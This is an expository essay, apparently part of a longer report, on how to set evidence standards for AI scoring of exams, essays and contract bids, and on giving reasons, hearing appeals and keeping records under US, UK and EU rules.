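In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, published the best-known rules for automated marking. (This is David Williamson of ETS, while Joanna Williamson wrote the Ofqual paper.) Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list three of the thresholds that testing organisations took from it:

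- The quadratic weighted kappa, or the correlation, between the machine's scores and human scores is at least 0.70.
- The weighted kappa is less than 0.10 below the figure for two human markers.
- The machine's average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

Texas uses almost the same numbers for its scoring engine.

Fixed thresholds are easy to check, and a vendor can't adjust them after seeing the results. These three also work well together because the rule on averages catches the severity that weighted kappa can miss.

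But the 0.70 threshold has little to do with what happens to candidates. It is based on the fact that two sets of scores correlated at 0.70 share about half their variance (0.70² = 0.49), which doesn't explain why half is enough. Suppose an AI and a human marker give scores with the same average and standard deviation, and the scores correlate at 0.70. If the cut score is at the average, they make different pass/fail decisions for 25% of candidates. If it is two standard deviations below the average, they do so for only 3%.

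Even a perfect scorer can fail the threshold, because noise in human scores limits how well any scorer can match them. A perfect scorer's scores would correlate at only about 0.51 with those of a single NeurIPS reviewer.

Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which the engine easily met the rules, with a weighted kappa of 0.86, but predicted quality poorly. It removed only 25% of the squared error in predicting the average score that many human raters would give. This example is weaker than it looks, because a kappa of 0.86 implies a reduction of at least 43% on the same answers if the raters' errors are independent of the engine's. The two numbers probably come from different samples, or the 25% is a poor estimate.

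The 2012 rules were also meant for automated scores that complement human ones in high-stakes tests. Williamson and colleagues wanted other evidence too, such as the effects on different groups of candidates. An organisation that cites 0.70 to justify letting an AI score alone is using the rule for something it wasn't designed for.

Another common threshold is 0.80 for Krippendorff's alpha. Haldar and Hockenmaier call it the accepted level for good agreement, and none of their three models reached it when judging summaries and chatbot conversations. But people often don't reach it either. On one set of news summaries in their study, the experts' agreement was 0.41 in the first round of scoring and 0.71 in the second.

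Krippendorff's guidance usefully requires a large enough sample. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, which draws on his 2019 book, showing that alpha is at least 0.80 with four equally common categories takes 139 coded items at the usual 5% significance level. However, the guidance is for researchers who sort text into categories and draw conclusions from the whole collection. Random mistakes partly cancel out across a collection, but not for a student who gets only one result.

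### Parity with human scorers

A parity standard adapts to the difficulty of the task, because it compares the AI with the people who would otherwise do the work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea into a procedure with a pass mark. It uses the method of holding out one panel member at a time:

1. At least three people score the same random sample of submissions, and so does the AI. A sample of 50 to 100 is usually enough.
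2. The evaluator holds out one person, say Carla. For each submission, the evaluator measures how far Carla's score and the AI's score are from the other people's scores.
3. The evaluator calculates how often the AI is at least as close as Carla, and how often Carla is at least as close as the AI.
4. A statistical test checks whether the AI's share is higher than Carla's share minus a margin.
5. The evaluator repeats this with each person held out and corrects for running several tests. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

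Suppose that on 100 essays the AI is closer than Carla 45 times, Carla is closer 45 times, and they tie 10 times. Counting ties for both, each has a share of 55%. The AI passes against Carla with a margin of 0.2 but fails with a margin of 0.1, because 100 essays are too few to rule out a difference of 0.1.

The choice of margin often decides whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues tried different margins with four models on ten datasets. Below 0.05, every model failed on all but one dataset, and above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset.

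They suggest a margin of 0.2 when the human scorers are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They reason that experts cost more, so replacing them saves more. That is a value judgement, and it is questionable when people can challenge the decision, because a student who gets the wrong mark gains nothing from the university's savings. With a margin of 0.2, an AI could be further than Carla from the other markers on 50 essays in every 100, closer on only 40, and still pass if the sample were large enough.

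A scorer can also pass without telling good work from bad. In one of the ten datasets, experts rated the factual consistency of news summaries and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, passed on this quality because it also gave the top score very often. Across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores.

The problem is worst when human scores are noisy. Suppose four reviewers rate each paper, with bell-shaped scores as noisy as those at NeurIPS. A program that gave every paper the average rating would be closer to three of the reviewers than the held-out fourth on about 61% of papers, so it would pass easily. Calderon and colleagues warn about weak human baselines and recommend always reporting how well the human raters agree.

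### Non-inferiority and the margin

An evaluator who finds "no significant difference" between an AI and human markers may have tested too few essays to detect one. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by starting from the assumption that the AI is worse than people by more than a set margin. The AI passes only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption. The alternative annotator test works this way, and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer test that does too.

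In the newer test, the evaluator draws a random sample of submissions and three human scores for each, then replaces one of the three with the AI's score. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and the mixed panel, and repeat the process several hundred times. The AI passes if the mixed panel's alpha is within the margin of the human panel's in at least 95% of the repetitions. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, a program that gives every submission the average score would normally fail.

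The default margin allows disagreement to rise by 10%. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The AI's agreement with a person can be even lower, about 0.54, because only two of the mixed panel's three pairs include the AI.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets each. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With whichever prompt worked best for each model, they passed in 47%, though choosing prompts after seeing the results raises the figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

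One dataset, of labelled photographs, had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the test picked good scorers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works where there is a right answer, but essays and bids often don't have one.

Passing the test means little if the people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

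The organisation must choose its margin before testing, because otherwise it can pick one that its preferred model passes. No statistical method can choose the margin for it. A margin stated in alpha is hard for students or bidders to judge, so a limit on how many more people may get a different result would be clearer.

### How often comparable cases get different results

An outcome standard starts from the typical size of the error in a score, which testing specialists call the standard error of measurement:

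standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is 3.2 marks. If errors follow a bell curve, a submission whose true score is 2 marks above the pass mark will fail 26% of the time. At a reliability of 0.97, the standard error is 1.7 marks and the same submission will fail 12% of the time.

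For comparable cases, the more important figure is how often two submissions that deserve the same score get different results. If each fails with probability p and their errors are independent, they get different results with probability 2p(1 − p). The table shows how this probability changes with the distance between the deserved score and the cut.

| Distance from the cut | Reliability 0.80 | Reliability 0.90 | Reliability 0.97 |
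|---|---|---|---|
| 0 marks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 marks | 44% | 39% | 22% |
| 5 marks | 23% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 10 marks | 2.5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Tenders are harder because the cutoff for each bid is effectively its rival's score. If two bids truly differ by 2 marks, the worse one wins 33% of the time at a reliability of 0.90 and 21% of the time at 0.97. Reducing that to 5% would require a reliability of about 0.993.

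For these calculations, the reliability coefficient must count the model's stable quirks as error, as well as differences between reruns.

The number of candidates near the cut determines how reliable a scorer needs to be. Adding up 2p(1 − p) over all distances from the cut gives an approximate rule:

share with different results ≈ 1.13 × standard error × share of candidates per mark near the cut

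Suppose an organisation wants no more than 5% of candidates to get a different result if it scores everyone again independently. If the scores are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10, the scoring needs the following reliability.

| Share of candidates who fail | Candidates per mark near the cut | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 0.99 |
| 12% | 2% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.80 |

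A reliability of 0.80 is enough for one exam and far too low for another, even though the limit on different results is the same for both.

Casabianca and colleagues found a similar dependence with real test-takers. They added noise to the engine's scores on one writing question in an English test taken by 11,532 school students, which lowered the weighted kappa from 0.90 to 0.62. The question was worth under 5% of the marks, and 97% of students stayed in the performance level that human scoring had given them. On a shortened version of the test, where the question was worth 9%, only 90% did, compared with 96% when slightly less noise was added. Most of the drop from 96% to 90% came from a single cut score, probably because about 6% of students shared a total score that moved across it.

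Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, also propose measuring decisions at a cutoff. Their "decision consistency" is how often the AI and a group of people put an item on the same side of the cutoff. When they used five commercial models to rate whether text was toxic, the model chosen using the usual agreement measures performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen using their approach.

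Outcome standards have weaknesses too. The number of candidates near the cut can change from year to year, and estimates of the standard error depend on assumptions about how errors behave. An overall limit can also hide a serious problem for a small group. In the last row of the table, only 5% of all candidates would get a different result if they were scored again, but about half of those who failed the first time would pass. An organisation should therefore set two limits, one for all candidates and one for those near the cut.

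### "Humans are inconsistent too"

Supporters of AI scoring often argue that people are inconsistent too, so an AI that matches them is good enough. This argument has merit because the alternative to an AI scorer is usually a tired examiner or a busy reviewer, and rejecting an AI for its mistakes helps no one if human scorers make just as many.

However, matching the consistency of human panels shows only that using AI makes things no worse, and the existing process may already be unacceptable. At NeurIPS, about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee, and an equally inconsistent AI would keep that problem. People may have tolerated it because adding reviewers is expensive. If AI makes extra scoring cheap, they have less reason to tolerate it, although extra scoring helps only when the scorers make different mistakes.

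The AI must also be compared with the whole process it would replace. A committee of four NeurIPS reviewers has a reliability of about 0.58, compared with 0.26 for one reviewer, so an AI that is only as reliable as one reviewer would be a poor replacement for the committee.

A further objection is that one model repeats its errors for everyone, while the errors of different people partly cancel. Suppose a student's final mark is the average of eight papers, and the marking error on each has a standard deviation of 4 marks. If eight examiners make independent errors, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 1.4 marks. If one AI marks all eight papers and its errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because it marks down the student's writing style, the standard deviation is 3.0 marks. The AI is as accurate as the examiners on each paper, but its error in the final mark is typically about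 twice as large. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and an evaluator could estimate the actual value by having several people mark every paper from a sample of students.

Supporters of AI scoring can reply that an organisation can find and correct a shared error more easily than the different quirks of a thousand examiners. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias (0.002), so a buyer who noticed the bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash could have switched to Pro.

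Checks on an AI's marking work best for large errors that someone thinks to look for. Suppose the differences between the AI's marks and a blind human marker's have a standard deviation of 7. If the AI marks a group of students 5 marks too low, double-marking about 20 of their scripts will probably reveal it. Finding a 1-mark error would take about 400 scripts. If the human markers have the same bias, comparing the AI with them won't reveal it, though a matched-pair test might.

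Supporters can also point out that when two students deserve the same mark, it is unfair for only one to pass because of who marked their work, even if both had the same chance beforehand. But an error that an AI repeats across all students can be just as inconsistent. If the AI always marks students down for informal writing, which the criteria ignore, comparable students get different marks every year, and those who write informally always get the lower ones.

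Evidence can show how large random errors and errors concentrated on one group are, but deciding which kind is worse is a value judgement. There is a good case that concentrated errors are worse, because they can affect the same person in one decision after another. That case depends on whether the organisation can discover the error, since an organisation that finds a concentrated error and re-marks the affected work may treat people more fairly than one whose errors are random.

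### When more than one score is right

Experts can reasonably disagree about an essay, so there may be no single right score for the AI to match. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three reasons why human ratings differ: people interpret the task differently, they make mistakes, and they have to choose one answer when they think several are reasonable. If a person and an AI both consider two answers reasonable but choose different ones, an ordinary agreement figure counts this as an error.

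Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people for every rating they consider reasonable. Markers could do this by giving a range. If Ana would accept any mark from 58 to 64 and Ben any mark from 62 to 68, both would accept an AI's mark of 63. With a cut score of 60, Ana would accept either a pass or a fail.

Reasonable disagreement among experts is a good reason to be flexible about how closely AI scores match a panel's, but it doesn't justify inconsistency between candidates. If 59 and 61 are both defensible marks for two equally good essays, the university can choose either mark for both. If it gives one student 59 and the other 61, and the pass mark lies between them, only one passes. Reasonable disagreement is therefore a reason to rely less on strict agreement thresholds and more on direct tests of comparable cases.

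### Standards for four uses

In a paper for Ofqual, Williamson says that more evidence should be required as the stakes and the AI's influence on the result increase. The table applies this principle to four uses and separates what tests can establish from what the organisation has to decide.

| Use of the AI | Evidence needed | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Checking human scores | It flags wrong scores more often than right ones | How many second readings are worth paying for |
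| One scorer among several | The combined score is at least as accurate as the one it replaces | Which human process is the fair comparison |
| Scoring alone away from the cut | Errors big enough to reach the other side of the cut are rare, for every group tested | How rare they must be |
| Scoring alone throughout | Comparable cases rarely get different results, overall and near the cut | What limits to set, and whether the benefits justify the remaining errors |

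An AI needs the least consistency when it only checks human scores, because its own score is never part of the final score. The GRE, an admissions test for US graduate schools, has used ETS's older e-rater engine in this way. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) explain that the human score is used alone if the engine's score is close to it. Otherwise, a second person reads the essay, and the two human scores are averaged. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* reports that the test used a difference of 0.5 points as the threshold for a second reading.

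Errors by the checker mainly cost money. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), researchers deliberately biased the engine. This raised the need for extra readings by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the final writing scores improved. A checker can't catch mistakes it shares with the human marker, so people should also re-mark a random sample.

When the AI is one scorer among several, it may be consistent enough to add to the human markers but not to replace one of them. Suppose human markers' errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks and are independent of one another, while the AI's errors correlate with theirs at 0.1. If essays currently get one human marker, averaging in the AI's score improves accuracy as long as the AI's errors have a standard deviation below about 6.5. If the AI replaces one of two human markers, that standard deviation must be below about 3.6 to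 improve accuracy.

If AI scores alone away from the cut, people need to score the submissions in a band around it. With a standard error of 3.2 marks, a band extending 7.4 marks on each side gives a submission that deserves to pass at most a 1% chance of falling below the band. If the cut is at the average score and the standard deviation of scores is 10 marks, people would have to score 54% of submissions. With a standard error of 1.7 marks, a narrower band would give the same protection, and people would score about 31%.

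This approach works best with a single cut-off score. UK degree bands are mostly 10 marks wide, so most essays are within 5 marks of a boundary and nearly all of them would go to human markers. The calculation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so the organisation still needs blind checks outside the review band to find rare large mistakes.

An AI that does all the scoring alone must meet the outcome limits on the organisation's own submissions, including those near the cut-off. It should be at least as accurate as the whole human process it replaces, and it should pass matched-pair tests for features such as dialect and writing style. Williamson concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, so each qualification needs its own case. Close tenders need the strongest evidence, and the published studies of AI bid scoring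 don't report a reliability that a buyer could compare with the 0.993 calculated above.

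## Giving reasons and hearing appeals after AI scoring

An AI scorer can stay within every limit an organisation sets and still fail a student who deserved to pass. If it gives the wrong result to 1% of 10,000 candidates, those 100 people need a way to challenge their results, because the error rate doesn't identify which results are wrong.

### What a challenge requires

A workable challenge depends on four things that no reliability coefficient supplies:

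- criteria that the organisation published before people wrote their submissions
- reasons that refer to what this particular submission contains
- a record of how the organisation reached the score
- a review by someone who can reach a different result and has the authority to change the score

Disputes over US federal contracts show why the criteria and reasons matter. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. GAO checks whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the published criteria, but doesn't rescore the bids.

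GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026) concerned an order for cloud-computing services. The tender documents said evaluators would consider whether a bidder's past contracts were similar in "scope and scale", and Salient argued that scale included the contracts' dollar value. GAO disagreed, partly because the agency had never asked bidders for that value. An AI scorer whose prompt used "scale" without defining it might apply a meaning that the published documents don't support.

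In GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), TRAX claimed that the Army had treated comparable bids differently. It said its management structure had fewer layers than the winner's, yet only the winner got credit for a streamlined structure. To win on this point, a bidder must show that the agency withheld credit for something "substantively indistinguishable" from what the winner offered. GAO compared the two organisation charts and found that the winner's departments doing the work all reported directly to the program manager, while several of TRAX's reported through a deputy. TRAX lost the point because the Army had given a reason specific enough to check against both bids, and a reliability score of 0.97 would not have settled the dispute without one.

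Tillipman, in *Abdicated Judgment*, an essay on US procurement law, proposes similar conditions for AI evaluation tools. The tools should produce readable reasons, follow the published criteria and link each conclusion to the content of the proposal. Evaluators should be able to question, revise or reject the substance of a tool's output, not just edit its wording.

### Why running the model again is not a review

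Sending an essay back to the same model is the cheapest way to handle an appeal, but it is unlikely to correct a consistent error. Suppose an essay deserves 62 and the pass mark is 60, but the model scores it about 5 marks too low because of the student's style. Its scores average 57, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between runs, so a second run has about a 2% chance of reaching 60. Averaging ten new runs would reduce that chance to almost zero and make the organisation more confident in the wrong result. A human marker of average severity, whose errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks, would pass the essay about 69% of the time.

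Re-running the model can also pass students who should fail. If an essay deserves 58 and the model has no stable error but a run-to-run standard deviation of 3, each run has a 25% chance of reaching the pass mark of 60, so a quarter of the students in this position would win their appeals by chance.

A second run is still worth doing to catch clerical errors, such as a file that lost its last page or a score the software extracted wrongly. A different model is a better check on judgement, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

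A human reviewer should mark the work before reading the AI's score and reasons, because seeing the score first would pull the reviewer's mark towards it. The reviewer must also be free to disagree with the AI. Experts whose managers track how far they depart from the AI's scores, as in Zhejiang, are poorly placed to hear appeals against those scores.

As with flagged bids, human review is unfair if the reviewers are more lenient than the AI, because equally good students who didn't appeal don't benefit. Having the same reviewers mark a random sample of unchallenged work would show whether they are more lenient. If a reviewer finds an error that the AI probably repeated, such as a penalty for dialect, the organisation should look for other students affected by it, not just correct the one mark.

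### What a model's explanation is worth

The reasons a language model writes for a score may not describe how it produced that score, however fluent they are. An organisation that sends them to candidates as the explanation may therefore mislead them.

If a model writes the score first, it writes its reasons with that number already in the text. It will usually argue for that number, whether it happened to sample 54 or 61. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the score, but they may leave out other things that influenced it. In the test on conference papers described earlier, models gave hesitantly worded versions lower marks for soundness although the experiments were the same. A model reviewing a hesitant version could call the evidence weak without mentioning the hedging.

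Technical methods don't fully solve the problem of giving reasons for AI scores. Williamson warns that methods such as saliency analysis, which estimates how much each part of a text affected the output, can produce misleading explanations.

An evaluator can easily test a model's explanations by telling it in one request that it gave an essay 48, telling it in a separate request that it gave the same essay 68, and asking it to explain the score each time. If both explanations are equally convincing, the model's explanations are poor evidence of why any essay got its mark. The evaluator can also reuse the matched pairs from the style tests and check whether the explanations mention the feature that changed the score.

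Human examiners can't fully report why they chose a mark either. Tillipman points out that US courts expect officials to give a rational, documented explanation, not to disclose every mental step. But a human evaluator can answer questions, clarify a judgement and reconsider it. An agency using a commercial AI tool may have neither the contractual right nor the technical ability to find out how the tool weighed a proposal. An official could ask a chatbot follow-up questions, but the answers would be newly generated text, not a record of how it reached the score.

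A model's explanation can still be a useful draft of the reasons for a mark. An examiner can check a claim such as "this essay never defines inflation" by reading the essay. An examiner who has confirmed the claims and agrees that they justify the mark under the criteria can defend it on appeal, even if nobody knows how the model arrived at it.

### Ofqual's position and the case for AI marking

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, requires human judgement in marking decisions, so an exam board that used AI as the sole or primary marker would break its current rules. That arrangement would also make appeals hardest. Ofqual also cites the risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency. It is much more open to AI that checks human marking. In a working paper Ofqual published on 14 January 2026, Williamson calls quality assurance a promising use of AI and says Ofqual particularly supports work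 on it. For AI that generates marks, Williamson asks for evidence specific to each qualification, covering its candidates, its question types and the knowledge or skills it tests.

The paper leaves open how much human involvement would be enough if the rules changed. People could second-mark every script, second-mark some, or only monitor the overall statistics. In the last two cases, a student might appeal against a mark that no person had considered.

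Ofqual's chief regulator has told MPs that appeals would be hard to run if AI were the primary marker. One reason may be how England reviews GCSE and A-level marking. A reviewer changes the original mark only if it contains an error, such as an unreasonable use of academic judgement. This protects a human examiner's mark when another examiner would have given a slightly different one. Ofqual would have to decide whether to protect an AI's mark in the same way, although no examiner exercised judgement in reaching it.

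Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking in high-stakes exams, given the right conditions and safeguards. It could be quicker and cheaper, need fewer examiners and apply the criteria more consistently. Supporters can also argue that it would improve appeals. Software can save a complete record of every mark, while an examiner may leave only a few annotations. If an exam board discovers a fault, it can rescore every affected script, including those of students who never complained. The savings could fund free human re-marks, so students wouldn't need a school or parent willing to pay for one.

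These are good arguments for a system in which any student can easily get a human re-mark, but they are much weaker if the board spends the savings elsewhere. Reducing human marking also risks a loss of assessment expertise, according to Williamson. A board that stopped employing most of its examiners would eventually struggle to find experienced people to hear appeals.

### TRAX and the mistaken weakness

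In the US, bidders have tried to challenge AI evaluation without being able to show that AI was used. One of them, TRAX, had bid for a contract to support weapons testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. An Army evaluation board listed the strengths and weaknesses of each proposal. A senior official then chose Southwest Range Services at $449.4 million, $29.4 million more than TRAX's price, because its technical proposal seemed better.

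In one of its findings against TRAX, the board recorded a weakness because it believed TRAX planned to copy the missile range's organisational structure when reassigning existing staff. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded that the weakness was a mistake.

GAO nevertheless denied the protest on 14 May 2026, concluding that the mistake had not harmed TRAX's chances of winning. The official had listed the weakness when comparing the bids but had not relied on it to explain why Southwest Range's proposal was superior, and the weakness fell under the less important of two technical subfactors. GAO did not mention AI in its decision, so it did not approve AI evaluation or find that the Army had used it.

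TRAX sued in late July 2026. According to Robles, TRAX called the weakness a "classic AI hallucination" in its complaint and said nobody on the evaluation board had checked it. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that the Army says the official who chose the winner did not use AI. TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the board did. News coverage up to early December 2026 reported no ruling.

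It is unclear from the mistake whether a person or a model made it. TRAX acknowledged that the idea of mirroring appeared elsewhere in its proposal, and a hurried person could have misapplied it as easily as a model. GAO would have reasoned the same way in either case, because its reasoning depended on whether the mistake could have changed the award.

That question is easier to answer when a tender uses a points formula, because a reviewer can correct the score and recalculate the total. In the TRAX case, the official weighed strengths and weaknesses in prose, and GAO inferred from the written decision which findings had mattered. That inference would be much less safe if an AI had drafted the decision, because a weakness could influence the model's recommendation without appearing in its written reasons.

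### Proving that an agency used AI

Salient alleged that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency answered that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient didn't respond, so GAO treated the claim as abandoned and dismissed it in a footnote. GAO never considered whether the agency had used AI or whether doing so would have been improper.

Timm (2026), a lawyer who represents contractors, says in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* that Salient dropped the argument for lack of evidence. That is plausible, but GAO's decision doesn't explain why Salient dropped it. Timm also wrote in July 2026 that no protest about AI evaluation had yet been decided on its merits.

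Bidders are in a difficult position because the agency holds nearly all the evidence. White House memos from 2025 require civilian agencies to tell bidders about "high-impact" uses of AI, but exempt the Defense Department. Timm found only a handful of tenders that warned of AI evaluation, all from the Defense Department. Civilian agencies had listed more than 50 uses of AI in procurement or administration and labelled just one as high-impact. A losing bidder therefore can't take an agency's silence as a sign that people did all the evaluation. These figures don't show 50 breaches of the rules, though, because many of the listed uses may have nothing to do with scoring bids.

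Disclosing the use of AI may not help much on its own. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a US Special Operations Command tender that said AI might highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks in proposals, and people would make all the final judgements. The tender called the tool "an output-only system" and said "Any generated report data is not saved." A losing bidder would know that AI might have read its proposal but could not find out what the AI's report contained.

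National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) suggests looking for signs of undisclosed AI, such as findings that misdescribe the proposal, stock phrases repeated across bidders, or criticisms unrelated to the criteria. Misdescriptions and unrelated criticisms are grounds for a challenge whoever wrote them. But these signs are weak evidence of AI, because human evaluators also misread documents and reuse phrases. It is more useful to ask the agency, at the meeting where it explains the result, which tools it used and at which stage.

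Ira Rushing, a contracts lawyer, told Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. The GAO decisions require less. In Salient's case, the agency only had to say that people had done the evaluation, because Salient didn't dispute that. A court might demand more in the TRAX case, particularly if it orders the Army to disclose how the board worked.

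### European rules on AI marking and automated decisions

Students in the European Union have more explicit protection. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Companies that supply them must document how they work, build in logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. A university that uses one must tell students, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act also entitles people to a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and of the AI's role in it.

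The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk requirements. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

Under European law, an AI that only looks for inconsistencies in completed human marking may fall outside the high-risk category, provided that it doesn't profile people and that a person properly reviews anything it flags. The rules are therefore less strict for AI that checks marks than for AI that awards them. Tender evaluation and peer review aren't on the high-risk list.

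The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

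A decision may still fall under this rule even if a person approves every score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI mark that examiners almost always accept. The regulation protects individuals, so a company that loses a tender can't rely on it.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive, allowing most solely automated decisions as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker is stricter than this general law.

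### Records to keep

An organisation has to save its records while it is scoring, because it may not be able to recreate them. The provider may have retired the model by the time someone appeals, and even the same model might return a different score. George Mason University advises US agencies to record how they used AI tools, what the tools produced, and which findings evaluators accepted or rejected. The records should last at least until the final deadline for a challenge and the end of any case already under way. For each round of scoring, they should include:

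- **Model version:** the provider, the exact model ID and the dates of use.
- **Prompt:** the full instructions, criteria and worked examples, with the date on which the organisation fixed them.
- **Settings:** the temperature if the model accepts one, the amount of reasoning, and the order and grouping of submissions.
- **Submission:** the text or file exactly as the model received it, since converting a document can remove tables or pages.
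- **All runs:** every complete reply, including failed and discarded ones, and the rule for combining them into a score.
- **Human changes:** who reviewed the score, what mark they gave before seeing the AI's, what they changed and why.
- **Test results:** the checks on repeatability, order, style and agreement with people, along with the limits the organisation set beforehand.
- **Appeals:** the outcome of each one, and what the organisation did to find other people affected by the same error.
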